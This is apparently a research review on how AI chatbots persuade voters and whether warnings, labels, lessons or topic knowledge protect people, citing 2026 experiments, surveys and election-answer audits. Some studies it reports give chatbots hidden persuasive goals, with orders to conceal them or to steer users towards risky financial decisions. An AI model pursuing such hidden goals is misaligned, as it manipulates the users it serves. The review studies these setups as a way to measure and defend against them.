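Professionals can also trust AI too little. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

Radiologists seem to discount AI in at least some routine work. A Swedish trial with about 55,000 women used an AI as an independent third reader of mammograms alongside two radiologists. Clinicians called women back in 4.6% of the cases that only the AI flagged, compared with 14.2% of those that only one radiologist flagged, DOTmed reports, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

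### From advice to persuasion

Professionals can reasonably follow an AI tool they expect to be reliable, even when its advice turns out to be wrong. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and an AI is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the AI is right about 69% of the time. A radiologist who has just seen ten correct suggestions in a row may therefore have good reason to follow the eleventh, but if it is wrong, researchers would still count the mistake as automation bias. A chatbot that openly argues for one side doesn't earn this kind of trust, so informed people may resist its arguments more.

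Professionals may also act on advice they don't believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to order further tests on anything the AI flagged, even if they doubted the finding. Voters face no such pressure to follow a chatbot's advice, but party loyalty may make them resist an unwelcome political argument. Radiologists seldom have a comparable attachment to a diagnosis.

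Another difference is that clinicians often work under time pressure and may accept advice to save time, while citizens can take as long as they like to check a claim, or not check it at all. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias and suggests that the effect depends on the task. How hard the advice is to check may matter more. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to an algorithm when its output was harder to verify.

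Because of these differences, the hospital percentages can't predict how much informed citizens' views would change. But the studies make it unlikely that general political knowledge fully protects people from wrong AI advice. Someone who can name the vice president and explain judicial review usually knows much less about drug pricing than a radiologist knows about mammograms, and wrong advice from a trusted system can mislead even experienced radiologists. The closest political parallel is a voter who asks a general-purpose chatbot for facts and expects a neutral answer, rather than one who debates a campaign's chatbot.

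## Experiments that warn or inform people about AI persuasion

Researchers can test whether information protects people from AI persuasion by giving it to a randomly chosen group before a chatbot argues with everyone in the study. Simply comparing informed and uninformed people can't show that knowledge protects them, because the two groups also differ in other ways.

Most experiments of this kind tell people about the AI, for example that it may be trying to persuade them. They therefore don't test the common view, which is about knowledge of the topic.

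### Labels

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. Knowing this doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference, although 92% of the people who saw one believed it. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 2.0. The AI label probably weakened the messages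 by less than a fifth, if at all.

Gallegos and colleagues also checked whether the effect of labels varied with people's prior knowledge of the policy, education or experience with AI, and found no significant differences. These checks don't show whether knowledgeable people changed their views less. If knowledgeable people had shifted by 6 points and everyone else by 12, with or without a label, the label would have made no difference in either group.

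A label saying that a chatbot is AI may fail because people already know it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), a version of GPT-5.6 argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 UK adults. At least 98% of every group recognised that they had talked to a chatbot, including the group that saw no label. A third group saw the label and also read the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order not to reveal its goal.

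| What participants saw | Average movement towards the chatbot's position, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the chatbot | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, goal and instructions | 6.3 |

People who knew the chatbot's goal moved about half as far and reported arguing against it more in their heads.

### Warnings about persuasion

A warning can work even if it doesn't reveal a particular chatbot's instructions. In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, the general warning was a short paragraph explaining that LLMs make unintentional errors, that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. The specific warning added that the AI had instructions to make the participant agree, or disagree, with the statement under discussion.

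In the first experiment, participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers measured four attitudes and a choice between two charities with opposing views on housing. In the second, each participant discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, on subjects such as the minimum wage and the death penalty. Grok argued against the participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle.

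| Experiment | People | Warning | Reduction in persuasion, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,992 | General | 1.8 (0.7 to 2.9) |
| 2 | 1,216 in total | General | 3.2 (0.0 to 6.5) |
| 2 | | Specific | 3.5 (0.1 to 6.9) |

Naming the direction of the argument in the warning added no detectable protection, but the second experiment was too small to rule out a difference of about 3 points between the two warnings.

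Orchinik and Rand pooled the experiments and estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. The true figure is less certain than that interval suggests. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points, and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points, which would make the reduction only about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very imprecise. Some of the change was probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent, so the percentages may understate the share of real persuasion that the warnings stopped.

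Warnings may also help outside politics. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people doing a medical task followed fewer incorrect AI suggestions when the researchers emphasised the AI's risk of error instead of its accuracy.

Warnings that continued throughout the conversation reduced persuasion the most. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an LLM with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. For about half of them, the chat window marked manipulative phrases and explained the tactic and the hidden goal behind them. These people moved 3.3 points towards the LLM's goal, compared with 15.3 points for the others.

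Ordinary software would struggle to match this because the interface took its explanations from the LLM's own plan for each reply, which an outside program couldn't see. When Smith and colleagues asked another LLM to identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human annotators. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosure didn't reliably protect people, or even led them to give biased advice more weight.

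None of these experiments found that warned people moved away from the AI's position on average. The clearest evidence is the 6.3-point movement in the study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, where participants started near the middle of the scale on average and were randomly assigned a policy to discuss. The remaining 3.3 points in the study by Smith and colleagues are harder to interpret because participants discussed statements they had rated low. Their ratings would probably have risen a little anyway, which could hide a small backfire effect.

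### When distrust blocks accurate information

The warnings in Orchinik and Rand's experiments did not significantly reduce general trust in generative AI; the estimated fall was 0.8 points out of 100. But the experiments did not test whether warned people also became less willing to accept accurate information, and a question about trust doesn't measure that.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that telling people a chatbot's goal could lead them to resist accurate information. An automated check rated about 96% of their chatbot's claims as accurate, so people who knew its goal were mostly resisting true statements. Their resistance wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a one-sided selection of true statements can mislead.

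The cost is clearer when the chatbot is correcting an error. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. GPT-4.1 then argued for the consensus among economists, with instructions to remain truthful. Before the conversation, chance assigned each person to one of four conditions:

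- no message
- a message that AI systems may be biased in general
- a message that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party
- a similar message about the opposing party, plus facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party.

Without a message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter message about the opposing party and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the longer message reduced the correction by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, 34% reversed their view without a message and 22% did after the longer one. Both messages about the opposing party weakened the correction significantly more than the message about bias in general.

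The facts about Altman were true, so accurate information about an AI company made people less likely to accept accurate information about economics. These participants wrote and argued more, as theories of motivated reasoning predict, and their trust in AI chatbots fell slightly.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that the messages worked differently for people who claimed to know more about the topic. All of those people held a view that experts reject (see the first section), so they are a poor guide to how well-informed people would react.

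Whether a general warning does more good than harm depends on how often chatbots mislead. Suppose a warning halves the effect of every conversation from 10 points to 5. If 70 conversations in 100 move people towards the truth and 30 move them away, the warning cuts the net gain from 400 points to 200. If 70 mislead and 30 inform, it cuts the net loss from 400 points to 200.

An ideal warning would weaken false arguments more than true ones. To test this, researchers would have to warn people before both kinds of argument, but DiGiuseppe and Robison studied only a truthful chatbot, and Smith and colleagues studied only a harmful one. Feedback on accuracy came closer to this ideal in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, because it made people trust a bad advisor less and a good one more.

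### Teaching people about AI and manipulation

Longer lessons might help people judge when to be suspicious. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested an interactive tutorial in which people play an LLM in training and learn how it comes to produce biased or persuasive text. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. The 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money for no good cause, or recommended hotels.

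The tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%. If half of the comparison group were persuaded, that would mean 37% of the tutorial group were. The evidence is weak because the interval runs from a 4% reduction to a 65% reduction. People were also persuaded less often in the charity conversations after the tutorial, so it may have made them more cautious about good causes as well as bad ones.

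In the same data, people who started with more AI expertise or education were not significantly harder to persuade, although the randomly assigned tutorial seems to have helped. People with AI expertise may know how to use AI without having thought much about how it persuades. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from expertise or education.

Inoculation is an older approach to the same problem. William McGuire proposed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), he thought exposure to weakened counterarguments prepares people to resist stronger ones later. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) describes an inoculation message as having two parts, a warning that a persuasive attack is coming and arguments or tools for resisting it. The warnings that Orchinik and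 Rand tested resemble the first part.

Many recent versions of inoculation teach people to recognise manipulative techniques instead of rebutting particular arguments. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell true from false without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which lessons about emotional manipulation helped people spot the technique, but helped them judge what was true only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

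Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested this approach against AI-written falsehoods with 749 Americans. One group learned about 13 persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and authority, practised spotting them, and read a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were, from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the lesson widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims, compared with no lesson.

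| Claims | Improvement in telling true from false |
|---|---|
| All claims | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Unfamiliar topics | 0.42 (interval 0.03 to 0.80) |
| Familiar topics | 0.04 (interval −0.43 to 0.50) |

Belief in true claims was almost identical with and without the lesson. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who lack the facts rely more on how a claim is presented, so they gain more from knowing what to look for. If so, lessons about manipulation could partly make up for a lack of topic knowledge. But participants reported their familiarity only after the lesson, and people can be familiar with a topic without knowing the relevant facts. Participants also judged single claims, and *AI Watchdog* notes that it is unclear whether such lessons carry over to conversations, where helpful and manipulative replies can alternate.

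### Knowledge of the topic

None of these experiments taught people facts about the topic, or prepared them for the AI's particular arguments, before the AI argued with them. This is the main gap in the evidence, because warnings and knowledge of the topic should protect people differently. In the Bayesian model, a warning makes every message from the chatbot seem less reliable, while a good lesson about the topic makes people's initial beliefs more certain and more accurate.

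Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of small firms would cut jobs after a minimum-wage rise. An unprepared person guesses 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and thinks the chatbot's claims have the same standard deviation. A warning raises the standard deviation the person assigns to the chatbot's claims to 35 points. An accurate lesson instead changes the person's own guess to 35% and reduces its standard deviation to 11.5 points.

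| Preparation | Estimate after a false claim of 70% | Estimate after a true claim of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| Warning about AI | 55% | 45% |
| Lesson about the topic | 44% | 34% |

The warning and the lesson both halve the weight the person gives the chatbot's claim. The warning reduces the damage from a false claim but makes a true one less useful. The lesson leaves the person closer to the truth whether the claim is true or false, because someone who already has roughly the right answer loses little by ignoring a chatbot that repeats it.

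A real lesson might be less effective, because it could contain errors or cover only a few well-known facts while the chatbot brings up many others. Rebuttals prepared in advance have the same weakness, since an LLM can switch to a different argument as soon as someone answers the first.

Testing a lesson also takes more people than testing a warning. A warning about how LLMs work is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of drug prices by itself, so researchers can let everyone talk to the chatbot and compare warned with unwarned people. A lesson about drug prices may change opinions before the conversation starts, so researchers need the design proposed in the first section, in which only some people in each group talk to the chatbot. Under that section's assumptions, detecting a 4-point reduction in persuasion takes about 1,200 people for a warning and 4,900 for a lesson.

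## Surveys and field data on who meets AI persuasion and who gains from information

Researchers decide who talks to a chatbot in an experiment, but elsewhere people mostly decide for themselves, and those who look for political information often already have some. Chatbots may therefore seldom reach the people whose views they would change most, whether by misleading or correcting them.

### The knowledge-gap hypothesis

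*Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, 1970) proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis, which holds that when news coverage of a topic increases, better-educated people learn about it faster than less-educated people. Suppose that after months of coverage, the share of people who can explain a new tax rises from 40% to 70% among graduates and from 20% to 35% among everyone else. Both groups have learned, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 35.

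Tichenor and colleagues gave several reasons for expecting this. Better-educated people tend to read more easily, have more background knowledge to connect with the news, know more people who discuss it, and choose to follow more of it. The gap may close if heavy coverage continues long enough for others to catch up, but it may remain if coverage stops once the most active people have learned the information. According to AURA Lab's *Knowledge gap*, the researchers also noted that intense conflict in a community can narrow gaps because it draws almost everyone's attention.

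Meta-analyses agree that educated people know more, but disagree on whether publicity widens the gap. Hwang and Jeong (2009), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis*, found a correlation of 0.28 between education and knowledge, but no sign that the gap grew over time or with more publicity. Lind and Boomgaarden, in *What we do and don't know*, covered studies from 1966 to 2018 and found that more media information widened gaps, while television tended to maintain them. Boukes and Vliegenthart (2019), in *The Knowledge Gap Across Modality*, describe the differences between news media as unclear.

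Lind and Boomgaarden also found that education was associated with knowledge only on topics that were not politically contested. On contested topics, people's answers may depend more on their political side. The hypothesis may therefore be better at predicting who learns a registration deadline than who accepts a disputed claim about immigration.

Critics of the hypothesis argue that motivation matters more than education. James Ettema and Gerald Kline proposed in 1977 that people learn what they have a reason to learn, so a farmer who left school early may know more about grain prices than a professor. Markus Prior's finding about people who prefer news to entertainment (see the first section) fits this view.

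If less-educated people learn less about politics because the information is hard to follow, a chatbot that explains it in plain language should narrow the gap between them and more-educated people. But if they learn less because they aren't interested, they won't ask the chatbot, and it will mostly inform people who were already paying attention.

### Whether chatbots narrow the gap

Some evidence suggests that chatbots make political information easier to use. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that answered questions from California's official voter guide. In October 2024, 1,463 Californian voters took a quiz about one of three ballot measures, using either the chatbot or a web version of the guide. On questions that required reading far into the guide, people with the chatbot were 18% more accurate and 10% faster. They were also about half as likely to be highly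 confident in a wrong answer. The chatbot did not improve accuracy on basic questions, which are answered at the start of the guide.

Ash and colleagues used a bidding task to measure how burdensome participants found answering another question. The chatbot reduced this burden mainly for people who knew less beforehand, and only when they had also learned how well they did on the earlier questions. A lower burden may encourage people to look things up, but it doesn't mean they know more. When participants took a similar quiz a week later without help, the two groups scored about the same.

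The experiment can't show whether chatbots narrow the gap in ordinary life. It gave everyone a source of information and a reason to use it, which removed the lack of motivation that is central to the motivation theory. Participants came from a paid survey platform and 80% counted as highly educated, so few of them resembled the people who would fall behind under the knowledge-gap hypothesis.

Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a similar experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. People who used an AI voter guide became more inclined to vote than people who used their own preferred sources, and they chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences. Whether these benefits narrow the gap between well-informed and poorly informed voters depends on who would use the guide if researchers hadn't asked them to.

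### Who uses chatbots for news and politics

Surveys suggest that chatbot use is more common among richer, younger and more politically engaged people. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% used chatbots. The Reuters Institute chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of almost 100,000 people surveyed in 48 markets used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier.

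| Type of use | Group with lower use | Group with higher use |
|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot use, US | Lower income: 41% | Upper income: 66% |
| Any chatbot use, US | Aged 65 or over: 23% | Aged 18–29: 66% |
| Weekly use for news, 48 markets | Not very interested in news: 7% | Extremely interested: 19% |
| Weekly use for news, 48 markets | Oldest group: 5% | Youngest group: 17% |

Chatbot use for news was also above average among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), who tend to be more interested in news. In the US, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to use chatbots.

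The difference by interest is the most relevant of these figures to who meets AI persuasion, but it doesn't show how much chatbot users know. Age probably has the opposite effect, since young adults have had less time to learn about politics. The interest figures also combine many countries, so some of the difference could come from countries where people both follow the news closely and use chatbots a lot. Pew's published breakdown of chatbot use covers income but not education. Some of the income difference may come from people's jobs, since 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work.

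People who use chatbots for news trust them more. In the Reuters data, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. In the Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues, trust in AI was the strongest predictor of how far participants' views moved. An experiment that assigns chatbots to everyone may therefore underestimate their effect on the people who would choose to use them.

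Three weeks before the midterm elections, 8% of U.S. adults said they used chatbots for election information (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), which covers the same survey, reports that 76% of those users wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. So about 3% of all adults were asking for help with their choice.

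#### Why the estimates disagree

Other surveys give much higher figures. In May 2026, 15% of registered voters planned to ask chatbots for political information, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). A National Conference on Citizenship survey found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information (reported in Schaul and Duncan, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, 2026).

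Differences in wording could account for much of this. People don't always do what they plan, and someone who has read an AI summary in a search engine might say they had used AI but not a chatbot. Survey results also differ on the trend. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, Haner (2026) reports that the share of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15% in a year. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Publishing trends for 2026* that the Reuters survey found no change in the US, but that survey asked about weekly use, so it could miss growth among occasional users.

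Answers to even a well-worded question depend on memory and honesty, and people report their news habits inaccurately, as the radio diaries in the first section showed. People who agree to take surveys may also differ from everyone else. Pew recruits its panel at random, but only 3% of the people it originally tried to reach answered the October survey. Weighting corrects for differences in characteristics such as age, but may not fully correct for an unusual willingness to answer questions.

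#### AI summaries

Search engines show AI-written text to many people who never open a chatbot. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see AI summaries at least sometimes, and in a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 60% said they read them. By comparison, 65% never get news from chatbots. Someone with no interest in politics might read an AI summary while looking up where to vote, so summaries probably reach poorly informed people more often than political chatbots do.

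Readers may also be less likely to check the sources behind these summaries. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people clicked on links to other websites less often when an AI summary appeared.

None of these figures measures persuasion. Most people who ask a chatbot about the news are using one that has not been instructed to change their minds, and in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, chatbots without such instructions had no detectable effect on policy opinions.

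### Errors in election answers

A chatbot with no political goal can still mislead people by making mistakes. Before the 2026 midterms, several organisations audited chatbots by asking them questions voters might ask and checking the answers.

The largest audit, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause a voter to miss a deadline or skip a required step (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, summarising an NPR report). Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude,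 objected that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the auditors partly used a connection meant for software developers. The auditors replied that they had compared this connection with the ordinary website and found similar answers.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT answers in autumn 2025. There were no factual errors in the 402 answers from early 2026, which covered only three states, but many were incomplete. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and only 39.4% of its answers on all subjects mentioned the state's official election website.

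For The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots named no congressional district in 48% of the guides and the wrong one in 22% of the rest, or about 11% of all guides. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the 48% as an error rate, although it counts missing answers.

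These audits asked different questions and counted errors differently, so their results can't be combined into one error rate or a trend. They do show that the risk depends heavily on the product and the question, and also on the language. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models with 2,400 prompts about elections in ten states and found that they did notably worse in Spanish. Such errors could widen an existing gap, because people who can't easily read official information in English have more reason to ask a chatbot in Spanish.

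Knowing a topic should protect people well against simple factual errors. A regular voter who knows that registration closes on 7 October will notice if a chatbot gives a date two weeks later, while a first-time voter may believe it and miss the deadline. However, audits of chatbot answers don't measure who asks these questions, who believes the answers or who checks them elsewhere.

They also don't show that chatbots change people's votes. In NPR's own test, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, four of them listed candidates for two invented voters, one liberal and one conservative, based on their stated preferences. Such a list might help people find candidates they agree with, or reinforce their existing views, but that is different from arguing them out of a position. These requests may also be rare. Anthropic said that people asked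 who or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. That is a share of all conversations, so the share of users who ever ask could be much higher.

### Who meets misinformation online

Researchers know more about exposure to misleading websites, because they can record what people visit or share instead of asking them. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg and colleagues (2019) linked Twitter accounts to voter records and found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. The users most likely to engage with them were conservative, older and highly engaged with political news.

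In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) found a similar pattern in web browsing. About 44% of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy site, but the 20% of people with the most conservative news diets made 62% of the visits.

Later data show less exposure, but it still varies greatly between people. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023) repeated the browsing analysis for the 2020 election and found that the share of Americans who visited an untrustworthy site had fallen to 26%. Older adults and conservatives were still the most exposed. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg studied 664,391 registered voters during the same election and found that 2,107 of them (0.3%) accounted for 80% of the fake news the group shared.

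In these findings, the people who encountered the most misinformation followed political news closely, which counts against the idea that misinformation mostly reaches people who ignore politics. They may not have known more about politics, since interest and knowledge differ. Inattentive people largely avoided sources of misinformation by avoiding political news in general. The receive-accept-sample model predicts that inattention protects people in this way.

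Heavy exposure doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. People who seek out partisan websites often agree with them already, so another article may change little. The Twitter study estimated exposure from posts by accounts that people followed, and users may have scrolled past many of those posts.

The pattern may not carry over to AI. These studies classified whole websites as unreliable, but a chatbot can give a false answer to anyone, including someone who has never visited a partisan site. Web tracking can show that a person opened ChatGPT, but usually not what answers they got. Data from the 2020 election also predate the wide use of chatbots.

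### Adding up movement across groups

Susceptibility and exposure can be combined in a simple calculation. For each group, multiply the number of people by the share whom the persuasion reaches and by how far it moves each of them. Suppose a chatbot promotes a false claim among 100 people, with these invented numbers:

| Invented example | Poorly informed | Well informed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 40 | 60 |
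| Share reached | 10% | 30% |
| People reached | 4 | 18 |
| Movement per person reached | 8 points | 4 points |
| Total movement | 32 points | 72 points |

The well-informed group accounts for 69% of the movement, even though each person in it moves only half as far. In the Reuters survey, 7% of uninterested people and 19% of extremely interested people use chatbots for news. If the chatbot reached those shares of the two groups instead, the totals would be about 22 and 46.

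Other plausible numbers reverse the conclusion. Each row below changes the original example in one way.

| Invented change | Total, poorly informed | Total, well informed |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reaches 25% of the poorly informed | 80 | 72 |
| It reaches 60% of both groups | 192 | 144 |
| 70 people are poorly informed and 30 are well informed | 56 | 36 |
| Well-informed people move only 1 point | 32 | 18 |

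With the other numbers unchanged, the poorly informed group contributes more if the chatbot reaches over 22.5% of that group, if the group includes more than 60 of the 100 people, or if well-informed people move less than about 1.8 points. AI search summaries are more likely than political chatbots to reach both groups equally. The common view could therefore be right about where misleading summaries do most of their harm but wrong about campaign chatbots, even if both groups are equally susceptible to each technology.

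The same calculation applies to accurate information. If the chatbot in the original example were correcting a mistake, poorly informed people would gain an average of 0.8 points across the whole group (32 divided by 40), and well-informed people 1.2. The knowledge gap would widen, even though each conversation helped a poorly informed person twice as much as a well-informed one. In an experiment that gave everyone the chatbot, the gap would narrow.

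Some of the movement may also spread to other people. Suppose everyone who moves passes on a quarter of their movement to each person they discuss politics with. If poorly informed people have one such contact and well-informed people have three, the total rises from 32 to 40 for the poorly informed and from 72 to 126 for the well-informed. Well-informed people's contacts may know less than they do, so a claim could reach inattentive people through an attentive friend.

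Turnout matters if the concern is an election result. If 40% of poorly informed people and 80% of well-informed people vote, movement among voters is about 13 points in the poorly informed group and 58 in the well-informed group.

But a shift in opinion changes a vote only if it makes someone switch candidates. Well-informed people often have firmer preferences, so a shift of 4 points may be far too small to make them switch. Suppose the chatbot changes the choice of two of the four poorly informed people it reaches, but only one of the 18 well-informed people. At the same turnout rates, each group would then cast an average of 0.8 changed votes, although the well-informed group accounts for more than twice as much movement in opinion.
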